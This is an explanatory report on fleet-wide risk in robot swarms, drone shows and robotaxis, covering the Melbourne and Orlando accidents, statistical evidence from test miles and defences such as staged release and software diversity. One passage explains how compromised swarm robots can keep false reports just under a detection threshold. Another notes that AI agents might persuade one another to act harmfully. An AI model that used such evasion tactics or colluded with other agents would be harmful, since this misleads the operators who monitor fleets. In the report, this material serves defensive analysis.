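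### Robots that send false data

A robot that drives normally can still mislead the others by sending false data. Researchers call such robots Byzantine, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) contrasts a dirty or damaged sensor that produces random values with a hacked robot that sends plausible but outdated information.

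One defence is a blockchain, a record that the robots maintain together so that no single robot can rewrite it. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes 12 physical robots that used a blockchain to agree on data despite false reports. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), simulated robots assess one another's recent reports about every eight minutes and vote on which robots to remove.

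An attacker can avoid detection by keeping false reports just within the swarm's rejection threshold. An earlier system rejected any report that differed from the swarm's average by more than 0.1, so the 2026 simulations included robots that always differed by 0.09. If a fifth of the robots report 0.09 below the average, and the swarm averages all reports, its estimate ends up about 0.02 too low. A stricter threshold would catch these robots but would also expel more robots that report accurately, especially where accurate readings differ because conditions vary from place to place.

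Voting also works only while most robots send correct readings. If the whole swarm has a sensor defect that appears in bright sunlight, the few robots in the shade will send correct readings and the others will outvote them.

### Assurance for emergent behaviour

A safety case for a swarm has to cover behaviour that no single robot has. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for this, adapted from a method for assuring machine learning. According to *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which takes its requirements from *AERoS*, the process sets safety requirements for the swarm's emergent properties instead of concentrating on individual robots. Such a requirement might limit how many robots can gather in front of a fire exit, rather than how fast each one moves.

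Testing every arrangement of a large swarm is impossible, so analysts often use models that count the robots in each state without tracking them individually. If each of 100 robots is working, anchored or dead, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign those states to individual robots, but only 5,151 sets of totals. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability of each outcome.

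Because this simplification keeps only totals, the model cannot distinguish ten dead robots scattered across a floor from ten in one corridor, although O'Keeffe's simulations show how different the results can be. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* also criticises earlier models for not using simulation data, without which it is hard to know whether their probabilities are realistic.

### The Melbourne drone show

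The drones in a light show do not react to one another as the members of a swarm do, although people often call them a swarm. A computer on the ground gives each drone its own list of timed positions. All the drones depend on the same flight plan and ground station, and they fly in the same weather.

Some faults affect only one drone, whereas wind affects the whole formation. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a show in which one of 540 drones climbed out of formation, possibly because vibration from a worn motor disrupted its sensor readings. Its motors cut out automatically at 196 metres, and it landed 50 metres beyond the area the operator had kept clear.

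On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 in the water, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. The drones weighed 725 grams each, flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding collisions. Their manufacturer set a wind limit of 8 m/s.

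The wind reached 9.9 m/s shortly after take-off and rose to 18.5 m/s as the drones moved out over the harbour. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the layers below and collided. At one point 397 were out of position, and at least 11 crossed the geofence, the electronic boundary of the flight area. The pilot ordered the drones to hold their positions, but even at full power their motors could not keep them up. Most sank into the harbour, and divers later recovered 236.

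Before launch, all 500 drones were within their individual limits, with accurate position fixes and a last ground wind reading of 7 m/s. But the wind limit also applied at the height of the show, where the pilot knew the wind was probably stronger. Because the drones were all in the same wind, most of them failed within about two minutes. In the binomial model of common-cause failure, this would be a shock that disables about 85% of the units.

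Testing a single drone would have revealed this shared cause, though such a test might miss a rare software defect. The operator's wind plan allowed the pilot to send one drone up first, and the ATSB thinks it highly likely that this drone would have met the same conditions. The pilot did not know about that option, and neither he nor the copilot knew that a recent software version displayed the wind speed on their screen. They were also short of time, because the harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes.

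The on-screen warnings suited a single drone better than a formation. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position triggered a "too far" warning, which the crew only had to monitor unless the distance kept growing. One such warning might mean little, but soon after take-off 85 drones showed errors, and every error whose type was visible was a "too far" warning. The software had no alert for wind above the limit. The 0.8-metre threshold was also loose for such a tight formation. Two drones 1.5 metres apart could each drift 0.75 metres towards the other and collide without triggering a warning.

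A single drone in trouble could fly back to its launch point, but the ATSB notes that sending the whole formation back would probably have caused many collisions. The safety distance from the public also depended on the wind limit. The operator's rules required at least 70 metres for a show at a height of 120 metres, but the pilot had left only 47 to 54 metres and raised the show to 126 metres. The wind that disabled the drones would also have raised the required distance to more than 100 metres. The ATSB found that the small safety zone did not contribute to the accident but increased the risk to bystanders.

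The operator has since begun test-flying individual drones before each show and added several points during the launch at which the crew can stop. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alert, which the company said it was considering.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a show with 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, beside Lake Eola in Orlando. Drones collided as they moved into their first pattern, and one struck a child in the face and chest, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator. The seven-year-old boy needed open-heart surgery (FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026)). The fault was in the show's set-up, and the wind was light, at about 3 m/s.

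According to the preliminary report, the crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the later findings identified the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off. The drones on the ground had not moved with the centre, so their planned paths no longer matched their starting points. The error might have been harmless if everything had moved together.

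The pilot had also entered a heading that was wrong by 7 degrees, which moved both the show and the geofence meant to protect spectators about 18 metres closer to the audience. The geofence's buffer was 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre, because the pilot had not updated the laptop after a change 12 days earlier. So each drone could stay within its programmed boundary and still be too close to people.

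When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. In a formation, a drone that follows a different plan from its neighbours is dangerous even if its plan is correct. The crew had removed two drones that did not recover from a reboot. If those were the two that missed the change, the mismatch did no harm.

About 48 drones, a tenth of the fleet, were lost or damaged. The pilot let the rest finish the show because he judged that pausing it and bringing them back through one another's flight paths would be more dangerous. They landed without further incident, though this does not show that a pause would have gone worse.

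Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check the settings before launch, so one person's mistake could affect all 500 drones. It now requires the chief pilot or a second-in-command to verify the settings. In 2025 the FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show.

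## What test miles and service records show about a fleet

If a car drives n miles without a certain kind of failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile. If the probability of failure is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound because a car with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

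In 2013, US traffic crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. One car driving 200 miles a day would take nearly 3,800 years to cover that distance, but 4,000 such cars would take about 11 months.

### One blackout is one observation

The 3/n rule assumes that each mile is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, which is a reasonable approximation for ordinary crashes. For a failure that affects many cars at once, the number of triggers matters more than the number of miles.

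If a thousand cars drive through one citywide blackout without a mass stoppage, they may cross 10,000 junctions with no working traffic lights. That is good evidence about how the software handles such junctions, but the blackout is only one test of whether the remote helpers and the mobile network can cope. If each blackout has the same chance of causing a mass stoppage, the 95% upper bound on that chance after m blackouts without one is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). The bound is 95% after one blackout and 26% after ten, and it falls below 5% only after 59. A city with one large blackout a year would take 59 years to get there. Running fleets of similar size and staffing in more cities would shorten that time, but adding cars in the same city would not.

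### Prior confidence and correlated tests

Engineers learn about a car before it goes on the road through simulation and checks of its backup systems. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. They state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, and the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it.

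Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, take a design goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If engineers are 90% confident before testing that the car meets this goal, the least favourable case is a 90% chance that it exactly meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the safe car are about 9 × e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. Engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, and the calculation still treats miles as independent.

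Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. In their model, a failure on one test can make a failure on the next more likely. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a program that passes once will pass 100,000 times, and the passes after the first add no evidence of reliability.

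Even a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a program's failure probability. In one of their cases, a program with a design goal of one failure in 100,000 tests passes 100,000 tests in a row. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. A 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated raises the bound to one in ten, about 2,000 times as high.

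More clean tests can lower confidence in a program. A program that fails once in 100,000 independent tests has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 of them, but less than a 0.005% chance of passing a million. A worse program whose results are perfectly correlated is as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one. A very long clean run therefore starts to favour a less reassuring explanation, such as tests that are too easy or a checking program that misses failures. A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation.

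These are worst-case results, and they depend on how much probability the engineers assign to correlation. The model covers correlation between successive runs of one program, not simultaneous failures across cars. It still shows that a fleet operator gains more by ruling out shared explanations for a clean record, such as mild weather or a quiet district, than by repeating the same miles.

### Evidence after an update

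In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come every week. But an operator can still count the old miles in part.

Conservative Bayesian inference can handle cases between these extremes. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, as the earlier example required. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more death-free miles the new version needs to reach the same 95% confidence, depending on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one.

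| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If engineers are only 80% confident that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. They no longer have 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, only this weaker belief about how it compares with its predecessor. A much longer clean record for the old version can eventually increase the miles needed, because the old version then looks so good that most of the remaining doubt is about whether the update made the car worse.

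The result depends on the confidence figure, which a company could estimate from the share of its past updates that made something worse. Waymo's August 2025 release, which made some cars drive past stopped school buses, would count as one such update. The same calculation works for a move to a new city if the figure instead measures confidence that the new city's roads are no more dangerous.

### Using early operation to justify a larger fleet

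In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) answer the more modest question of how likely a fleet is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap. They describe a process called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet's clean record justifies operating a larger fleet, whose clean record then justifies a still larger one.

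One method starts from the probability that the driving system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If that probability is 92%, a period without mishaps supports 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be free of them. For example, five vehicles that run for two years without a mishap accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600. The same five vehicles would take ten years to operate for that long. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will reach 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period covered stays at about 15 months or more.

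If a fleet adds machines at a constant rate from the start, its total operation grows with the square of time. The total therefore reaches six times its current value when the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its current age. The period covered runs from now until then, so it is always about 1.45 times the fleet's current age.

The result depends on the 92% chance of having no relevant fault. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for a vehicle that does a simple task in a factory or mine and whose software seldom changes. They recommend the method for robotaxis only in early operation, partly because a single mishap invalidates the argument.

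The method also counts a vehicle-month in a small fleet the same as one in a large fleet. Five cars cannot overload the remote helpers or fill a street, so their clean record is no evidence that 500 cars won't do so. Staged release, in which companies send an update to a few cars first, relies on similar reasoning and also misses problems that appear only when many cars have the update.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

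Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The crash counts in the table were calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals were calculated as if crashes were independent and the human rate were exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
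|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction in police-reportable crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. It was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, possibly because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the study covered only about 555,000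 miles there, in which average human drivers would have had about two crashes.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars also had fewer insurance claims than the general population of drivers, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injury over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

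Empty cars explain part of the difference in severity. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless cars' crashes, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. About half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. When they had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo's airbag figures suggest that empty cars are not the main reason for its lower crash rates, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

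The comparisons also leave out freeways, and Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would bring only about three deaths. The comparisons count collisions but not blocked streets, so the 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout would affect the figures only if a Waymo car was in a crash that hurt someone or set off an airbag.

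Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that dividing them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers pool different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a sound way to measure the service's effect so far, but it gives weak evidence about the latest release. The fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the whole fleet would have to run a new release for about 25 days, or 14 million miles, without a serious-injury crash before that release's record alone could show it was no worse than human drivers. If Waymo updated its cars every week, no release would reach that mileage.

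### Learning from shared data

A large fleet meets rare conditions sooner than one car does, so data on them can also accumulate faster. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes using the whole fleet's data to estimate the accident rate in each type of condition. Each car would then combine those rates with a record of where and when it drives.

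A fleet's average accident rate can hide cars that face much more danger. Suppose cars have one accident per 10 million miles in dry weather and ten in heavy rain. A fleet that does 5% of its driving in heavy rain averages about 1.5. A car that does half its driving in heavy rain has a rate of 5.5, almost four times the average. The company could restrict that car and leave the others in service.

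Popov tested the method on invented examples because public accident databases lacked the necessary detail. The method also assumes that an accident in one mile does not affect the next, so one blackout cannot be treated as many independent observations, even when data is shared.

### Whether a low average rate is enough

Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle is acceptably safe only if it meets a set of constraints, and lower total harm is just one of them. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it because it shifts danger onto people who did not choose to ride. They also object to unfair patterns of less serious harm. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

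Another objection, made in the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), is that average human driving is too low a bar. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but a crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

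The reply is that demanding perfection leads to more deaths. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (Colorado DOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants regulators to judge the cars on data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. Waymo's figures show no sign of the shift that Koopman and Widen imagine. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had.

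Service records are convincing evidence about ordinary crashes. Waymo's cars avoided about 55 serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, or about one every 5 million miles. But a faulty update sent to the whole fleet could cancel that benefit in a day if it caused serious-injury crashes in 55 of Waymo's 4,000 cars (1.4%). Nothing like this has happened, but we can't tell from the miles driven so far how likely it is, because each update is a new chance for it to happen.

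Someone who cares only about total harm should still accept some restrictions, because short ones do little harm. If passengers switched to average human drivers, taking the whole fleet off the road for a day would cause about 0.1 extra serious-injury crashes. A one-day ban is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-nine chance of preventing one such crash. A year off the road would cause about 40, so a long ban would need a much stronger justification.

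## Ways to reduce fleet-level risk

### Staged release

An operator can keep a faulty update away from most of a fleet by sending it to a few units first and widening the release only if no fault appears. As with test miles, the operator needs about 3/f unit-days (units multiplied by days) to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that makes each unit fail with probability f per day. For a fault that affects one unit in 1,000 each day, that is about 3,000 unit-days, or 100 units for 30 days.

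Rarer faults need much longer trials. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation per 13,000 car-days, so a trial with 100 cars would have needed more than a year to reveal it. A trial with 1,000 cars would have taken about 39 days, but a third of the fleet would have had the fault in the meantime. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each running 15 hours a day, would need nearly 14 years to reveal a fault that occurs once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish how reliable life-critical software is.

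Adding cars to a trial does not raise its chance of including a trigger that affects all of them at once. If a city has a large blackout once every two years on average, a 30-day trial has about a 4% chance of including one.

Delaying an update also leaves old defects in place. Suppose an update fixes a defect that makes one car in 10,000 fail each day. In a fleet of 4,000, trying the update on 100 cars for 30 days before sending it to the rest would allow about 12 failures that the fix would have prevented. If the update contains a new defect that makes one car in 1,000 fail each day, sending it to every car at once would cause four failures a day. An operator that recognises the problem after five failures and restores the old version a day later would have about nine failures, fewer than the 12 caused by the delay. If the repair takes ten days, the total is about 45, and the trial is worthwhile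 if the chance of such a defect is more than roughly one in four. This calculation treats all failures as equally serious, but a small chance of a defect that kills people can justify a long delay to a fix for missed pick-ups.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's faulty settings file of July 2024 had a failure rate at the opposite extreme. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that new code for the company's Windows program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. Files with new rules for spotting attacks, including the faulty one, did not go through these stages.

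CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a flaw in program code that caused no crashes until a new rule file triggered it. A version released in February defined a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Until July, every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. A stress test and four rule releases in March and April all went well. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value for that input. The program that checked new files let the file through because it also expected 21 inputs. Computers that received the file tried to read the missing value and crashed.

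CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024), less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024).

A trial on ten computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because each affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine message. CrowdStrike now sends rule files to successively larger groups of computers. But staged release of the program code had not caught the flaw in February, because no rule yet used the 21st input. Staying a version behind helped only if that version was older than February's. The simplest protection would have been to check that the value existed before reading it, and CrowdStrike added that check six days after the crash.

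Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The number of computers online took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level. A bad update could strand a fleet of cars in the same way by preventing them from starting, so each car needs a way to restore its old software without relying on the new version.

Operators can also release something other than what they tested. In November 2023 the electric-vehicle maker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificates instead of the build that had gone through beta testing (Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*). Rivian cancelled it within two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to NHTSA, and most of their infotainment features stopped working. Rivian's software chief told Electrek that the affected vehicles were about 3%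 of its consumer vehicles. Owners chose when to install the update, which probably kept the number down. Robotaxis that install updates automatically at their depots would not have this protection.

Restoring the previous software version can limit the damage from a faulty update, provided that version is safe. WardsAuto reports that Jeep withdrew its October 2025 update soon after release, but many owners had already downloaded it. Going back to the old software stopped the loss of power the update had caused. The Drive notes that this was safe because the update had not fixed anything critical. If the update had fixed a dangerous fault, going back would have restored that fault.

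### Software diversity

Running different programs on different units keeps a defect in one program from affecting every unit. The benefit depends on how often separately written programs fail in the same situations. Engineers first studied such shared failures in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among their versions determines each output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978.

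Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally difficult. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

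P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure probability of one version and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs.

Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that every programmer's version handles them correctly, and a tenth of programmers get each of the other inputs wrong. One version then fails on one input in 1,000. If versions failed independently, two would both fail on one input in a million, but in this example they both fail on one in 10,000. A majority vote among three versions fails about 1/3.6 as often as a single version, compared with about 1/330 as often if failures were independent. If more than half of programmers get an input wrong, voting makes a failure on that input more likely.

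In the same example, two cars with different software have a failure correlation of about 0.1 when they face the same situation, compared with 1 for identical cars. That is a large improvement, but in a fleet of 1,000 cars facing the same situation, this correlation would still account for nearly all the variance in the number that fail.

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program that decided whether radar echoes came from a threat. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six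 of those never failed.

At least two versions failed on each of 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two cases. Two programs, one from each university, failed together on 325 cases, when about two would be expected by chance. Four programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

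Diversity still helped. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and that both versions in an average pair failed together on about 13. A pair was therefore about 54 times as reliable as a single version, compared with about 1,900 times if failures had been independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues similarly conclude in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) that a diverse pair usually improves reliability by one or two orders of magnitude.

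Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. The programs they studied were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the explanation for the shared faults, that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, probably holds for driving too. Brilliant et al. (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such faults.

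Failures of AI models can be even more closely related. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave retail and finance tasks to pairs of AI agents, with the first agent passing its work to the second. When both agents were copies of one model, at least one failed on 2,418 of 6,000 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90%). Both failed on 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if the agents had failed independently.

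Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence between the two agents' failures but left it strong. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this dependence with the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for two models from the same vendor and 107 for models from different vendors. The gap between the last two could be due to chance, and changing vendors made no consistent difference in two other arrangements. When both agents used the same model, the second succeeded on 8% of the tasks the first had failed, compared with 13% when the models came from different vendors.

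In this set-up, a bad result from the first agent could also have spoiled the second's work, but the dependence persisted in the two other arrangements, where the agents did not see each other's output. The study's more serious limitation is that it used only one substitute model from the same vendor and one from another, and these differed in ability as well as vendor. Robots with different sensors and bodies could be more independent than these agents.

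Writing N versions of a program has traditionally cost about N times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code notes that language models have cut this cost and revived experiments with the approach. However, if the same model writes every version, the versions may well contain the same mistakes. Each version also runs on fewer units, so it accumulates service experience more slowly.

Updates can also weaken diversity. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detected attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of 170,603 test items, it misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. In a car, retraining the camera software could make it fail in situations where the lidar also fails, even as its average performance improved, so the operator would need to test the two together again.

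### Separation

Dividing a fleet among several independent servers can prevent one server crash from stopping every car. Suppose an operator of 4,000 cars replaces its one server with ten equally reliable ones, each running 400 cars. Stoppages become ten times as frequent, but each stops a tenth as many cars, so the average number of stopped cars stays the same. If the harm from a stoppage grows with the square of the number of cars it stops, the total harm falls by a factor of ten.

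The benefit depends on how the operator divides the cars. With one server per city, a server crash still stops every car in that city, although cars elsewhere do not add to the helpers' workload. Splitting each city's cars between two servers halves the number that stop together. On the two-lane road in the earlier blocking example, that would lower the chance of a complete block from 64% to 22%. The extra servers cost money, and they do not help if they all run the same faulty software or if the remaining server cannot handle the other's work.

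Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that dividing a fleet of financial AI agents into segments makes it harder for an attack to spread but does not remove the risk from a shared model. They add that agents could persuade one another to act harmfully, so limiting technical connections may not stop harmful behavior from spreading.

A limit on the number of cars in an area would reduce crowding. In a square kilometre with 15 km of two-lane street, a limit of 30 cars means at most one stopped car per kilometre of lane if the cars are spread evenly. Each kilometre of road would then have about a 3% chance of being completely blocked. Because cars bunch up, the limit would also have to apply to smaller areas, such as a few streets around a stadium. It would cost the operator most after concerts and fireworks, when demand is highest. The limit would also have to cover all companies together, since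 five companies with a limit of 30 each could put 150 cars in the same square kilometre.

Quarantine removes suspect units before they can affect others. If an infected robot normally comes within range of three vulnerable robots before it is repaired, the outbreak will shrink only if the operator isolates it in less than a third of the usual repair time. The robot should also leave the work area, because robots that shut down where they stood blocked corridors in O'Keeffe's swarm simulations. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of 4,000 cars each day takes 40 cars out of service, so false alarms limit how sensitive it can be. Quarantine is little use against a defect that every unit shares, because the whole fleet would be suspect.

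### Leaving the traffic lane without help

A car that can leave the traffic lane by itself does not need a data connection or an available remote helper to do so. It needs a time limit, for example a minute, so that it pulls over if no answer comes, whether the connection is lost or the helpers are overloaded.

When many cars pull over at once, they can run out of roadside space. The same square kilometre has 30 km of kerb. If 1% of the kerb is free and each car needs 7 metres, there is room for about 43 cars. With a limit of 30 cars, all of them would fit, though the free places might not be near the cars. Drones have a similar problem when they all return to base. An operator who sets return heights 5 metres apart between 25 and 115 metres can separate 19 drones, so a group of 50 would have to return in three waves.

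A fallback can also activate when nothing is wrong. In laboratory tests, Bloomfield and colleagues found that an automated golf cart sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close. After a single brake signal, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. They proposed that the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row, which would prevent some false stops but delay braking in a real emergency.

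A defect in the driving software may also disable the fallback if both use the same code. Feng and colleagues recommend checks while the robot is running and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. A separate safeguard could still work when the main software fails, but it adds cost and can cause unnecessary stops.

### Extra helpers and early suspension

In the earlier queue example, doubling the number of helpers would have kept all 800 cars moving. But if the extra helpers had been on standby and taken 20 minutes to arrive, about 250 cars would already have been waiting. Keeping the extra helpers on duty avoids this delay, but on most days the company would pay them to do very little.

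Suspending the service requires no extra helpers but takes time. If every trip lasts 20 minutes and the company stops accepting new ones, half of the occupied cars still have passengers ten minutes later. Once empty, the cars still have to drive through the same streets to park. The company therefore has to act before a long queue forms, without being sure that one will.

Suppose only one warning in ten precedes a real overload, and suspending service after a false warning cancels 2,000 trips. If the company acted on every warning, false warnings would cancel 18,000 trips for each overload prevented. A company that loses the fares but does not pay for blocked streets has a financial reason to wait too long. Withdrawing cars only from the affected district would reduce the fares lost by acting early.

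### A command to stop the whole fleet

A fleet-wide stop command could limit the harm from a dangerous defect much sooner than a corrected update could, but it also lets one mistake or one intruder stop every car. The example fleet of 1,000 units with β = 0.1 has a total stoppage about once every 270 years. If someone wrongly sends the stop command once every 50 years, total stoppages occur about once every 42 years, more than six times as often.

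The operator can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve the command and by limiting each command to one city. Both safeguards slow the response to a real emergency. The right instruction also depends on the fault. If cars can no longer recognise pedestrians, stopping immediately may be the least dangerous choice. For most other faults, the cars should pull over, or finish their trips and park.

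The stop command also cannot reach cars that have lost their connection. Operators can solve this by letting cars drive only while they keep receiving permission from a server. This guarantees that the operator can stop them, but every long network failure then stops many cars at once. Whether to require permission depends on whether cars without a connection are more dangerous moving or stopped. If they can drive safely without one, the requirement probably does more harm than good.

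A stop command also cannot undo harm. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if no control can intercept an irreversible action, monitoring does not change its probability and only preventive measures can lower it. That assumption is reasonable for the first crash a new defect causes, but too pessimistic for later crashes, because stopping the fleet after the first one can prevent them.

Operators can test the command on a few cars to check that they obey it, but that would not show whether the streets have room for a thousand cars to pull over at once. Of the measures in the table, only limits on numbers act mainly on harmful interaction. Limits on gain and rules about who goes first address it more directly.

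| Measure | Main mechanism it acts on | Tested on real fleets? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Shared defect | Yes; early-access release kept Tesla's 2021 braking fault to fewer than 12,000 cars |
| Restoring the old version | Shared defect | Yes, on Tesla and Jeep cars |
| Software diversity | Shared defect | No known fleet test; experiments used separate programs and AI agents |
| Independent servers | Lost shared service | No known public results |
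| Limits on units per area | Too many stops; harmful interaction | No known public results |
| Quarantine | Shared defect that spreads between units | No known fleet test; researchers have simulated shutting down faulty robots |
| Leaving the lane without help | Lost shared service | Partly; companies describe it for one car at a time |
| Extra helpers | Too many stops | Partly; Waymo says it has improved staffing but has published no results |
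| Early suspension | Too many stops | Partly; Waymo suspended service in the 2025 blackout, but 55 minutes after requests surged |
| Fleet-wide stop command | Shared defect, including an attack | No known public results |

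## Laws and standards that apply to whole fleets

Most rules for robots and driverless cars apply to a single unit or to how a company designs, tests and updates it. A few apply to the whole fleet, usually by regulating its size, its staffing or how quickly its operator must respond. China has regulated all three since about 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026.

### China's permit freeze

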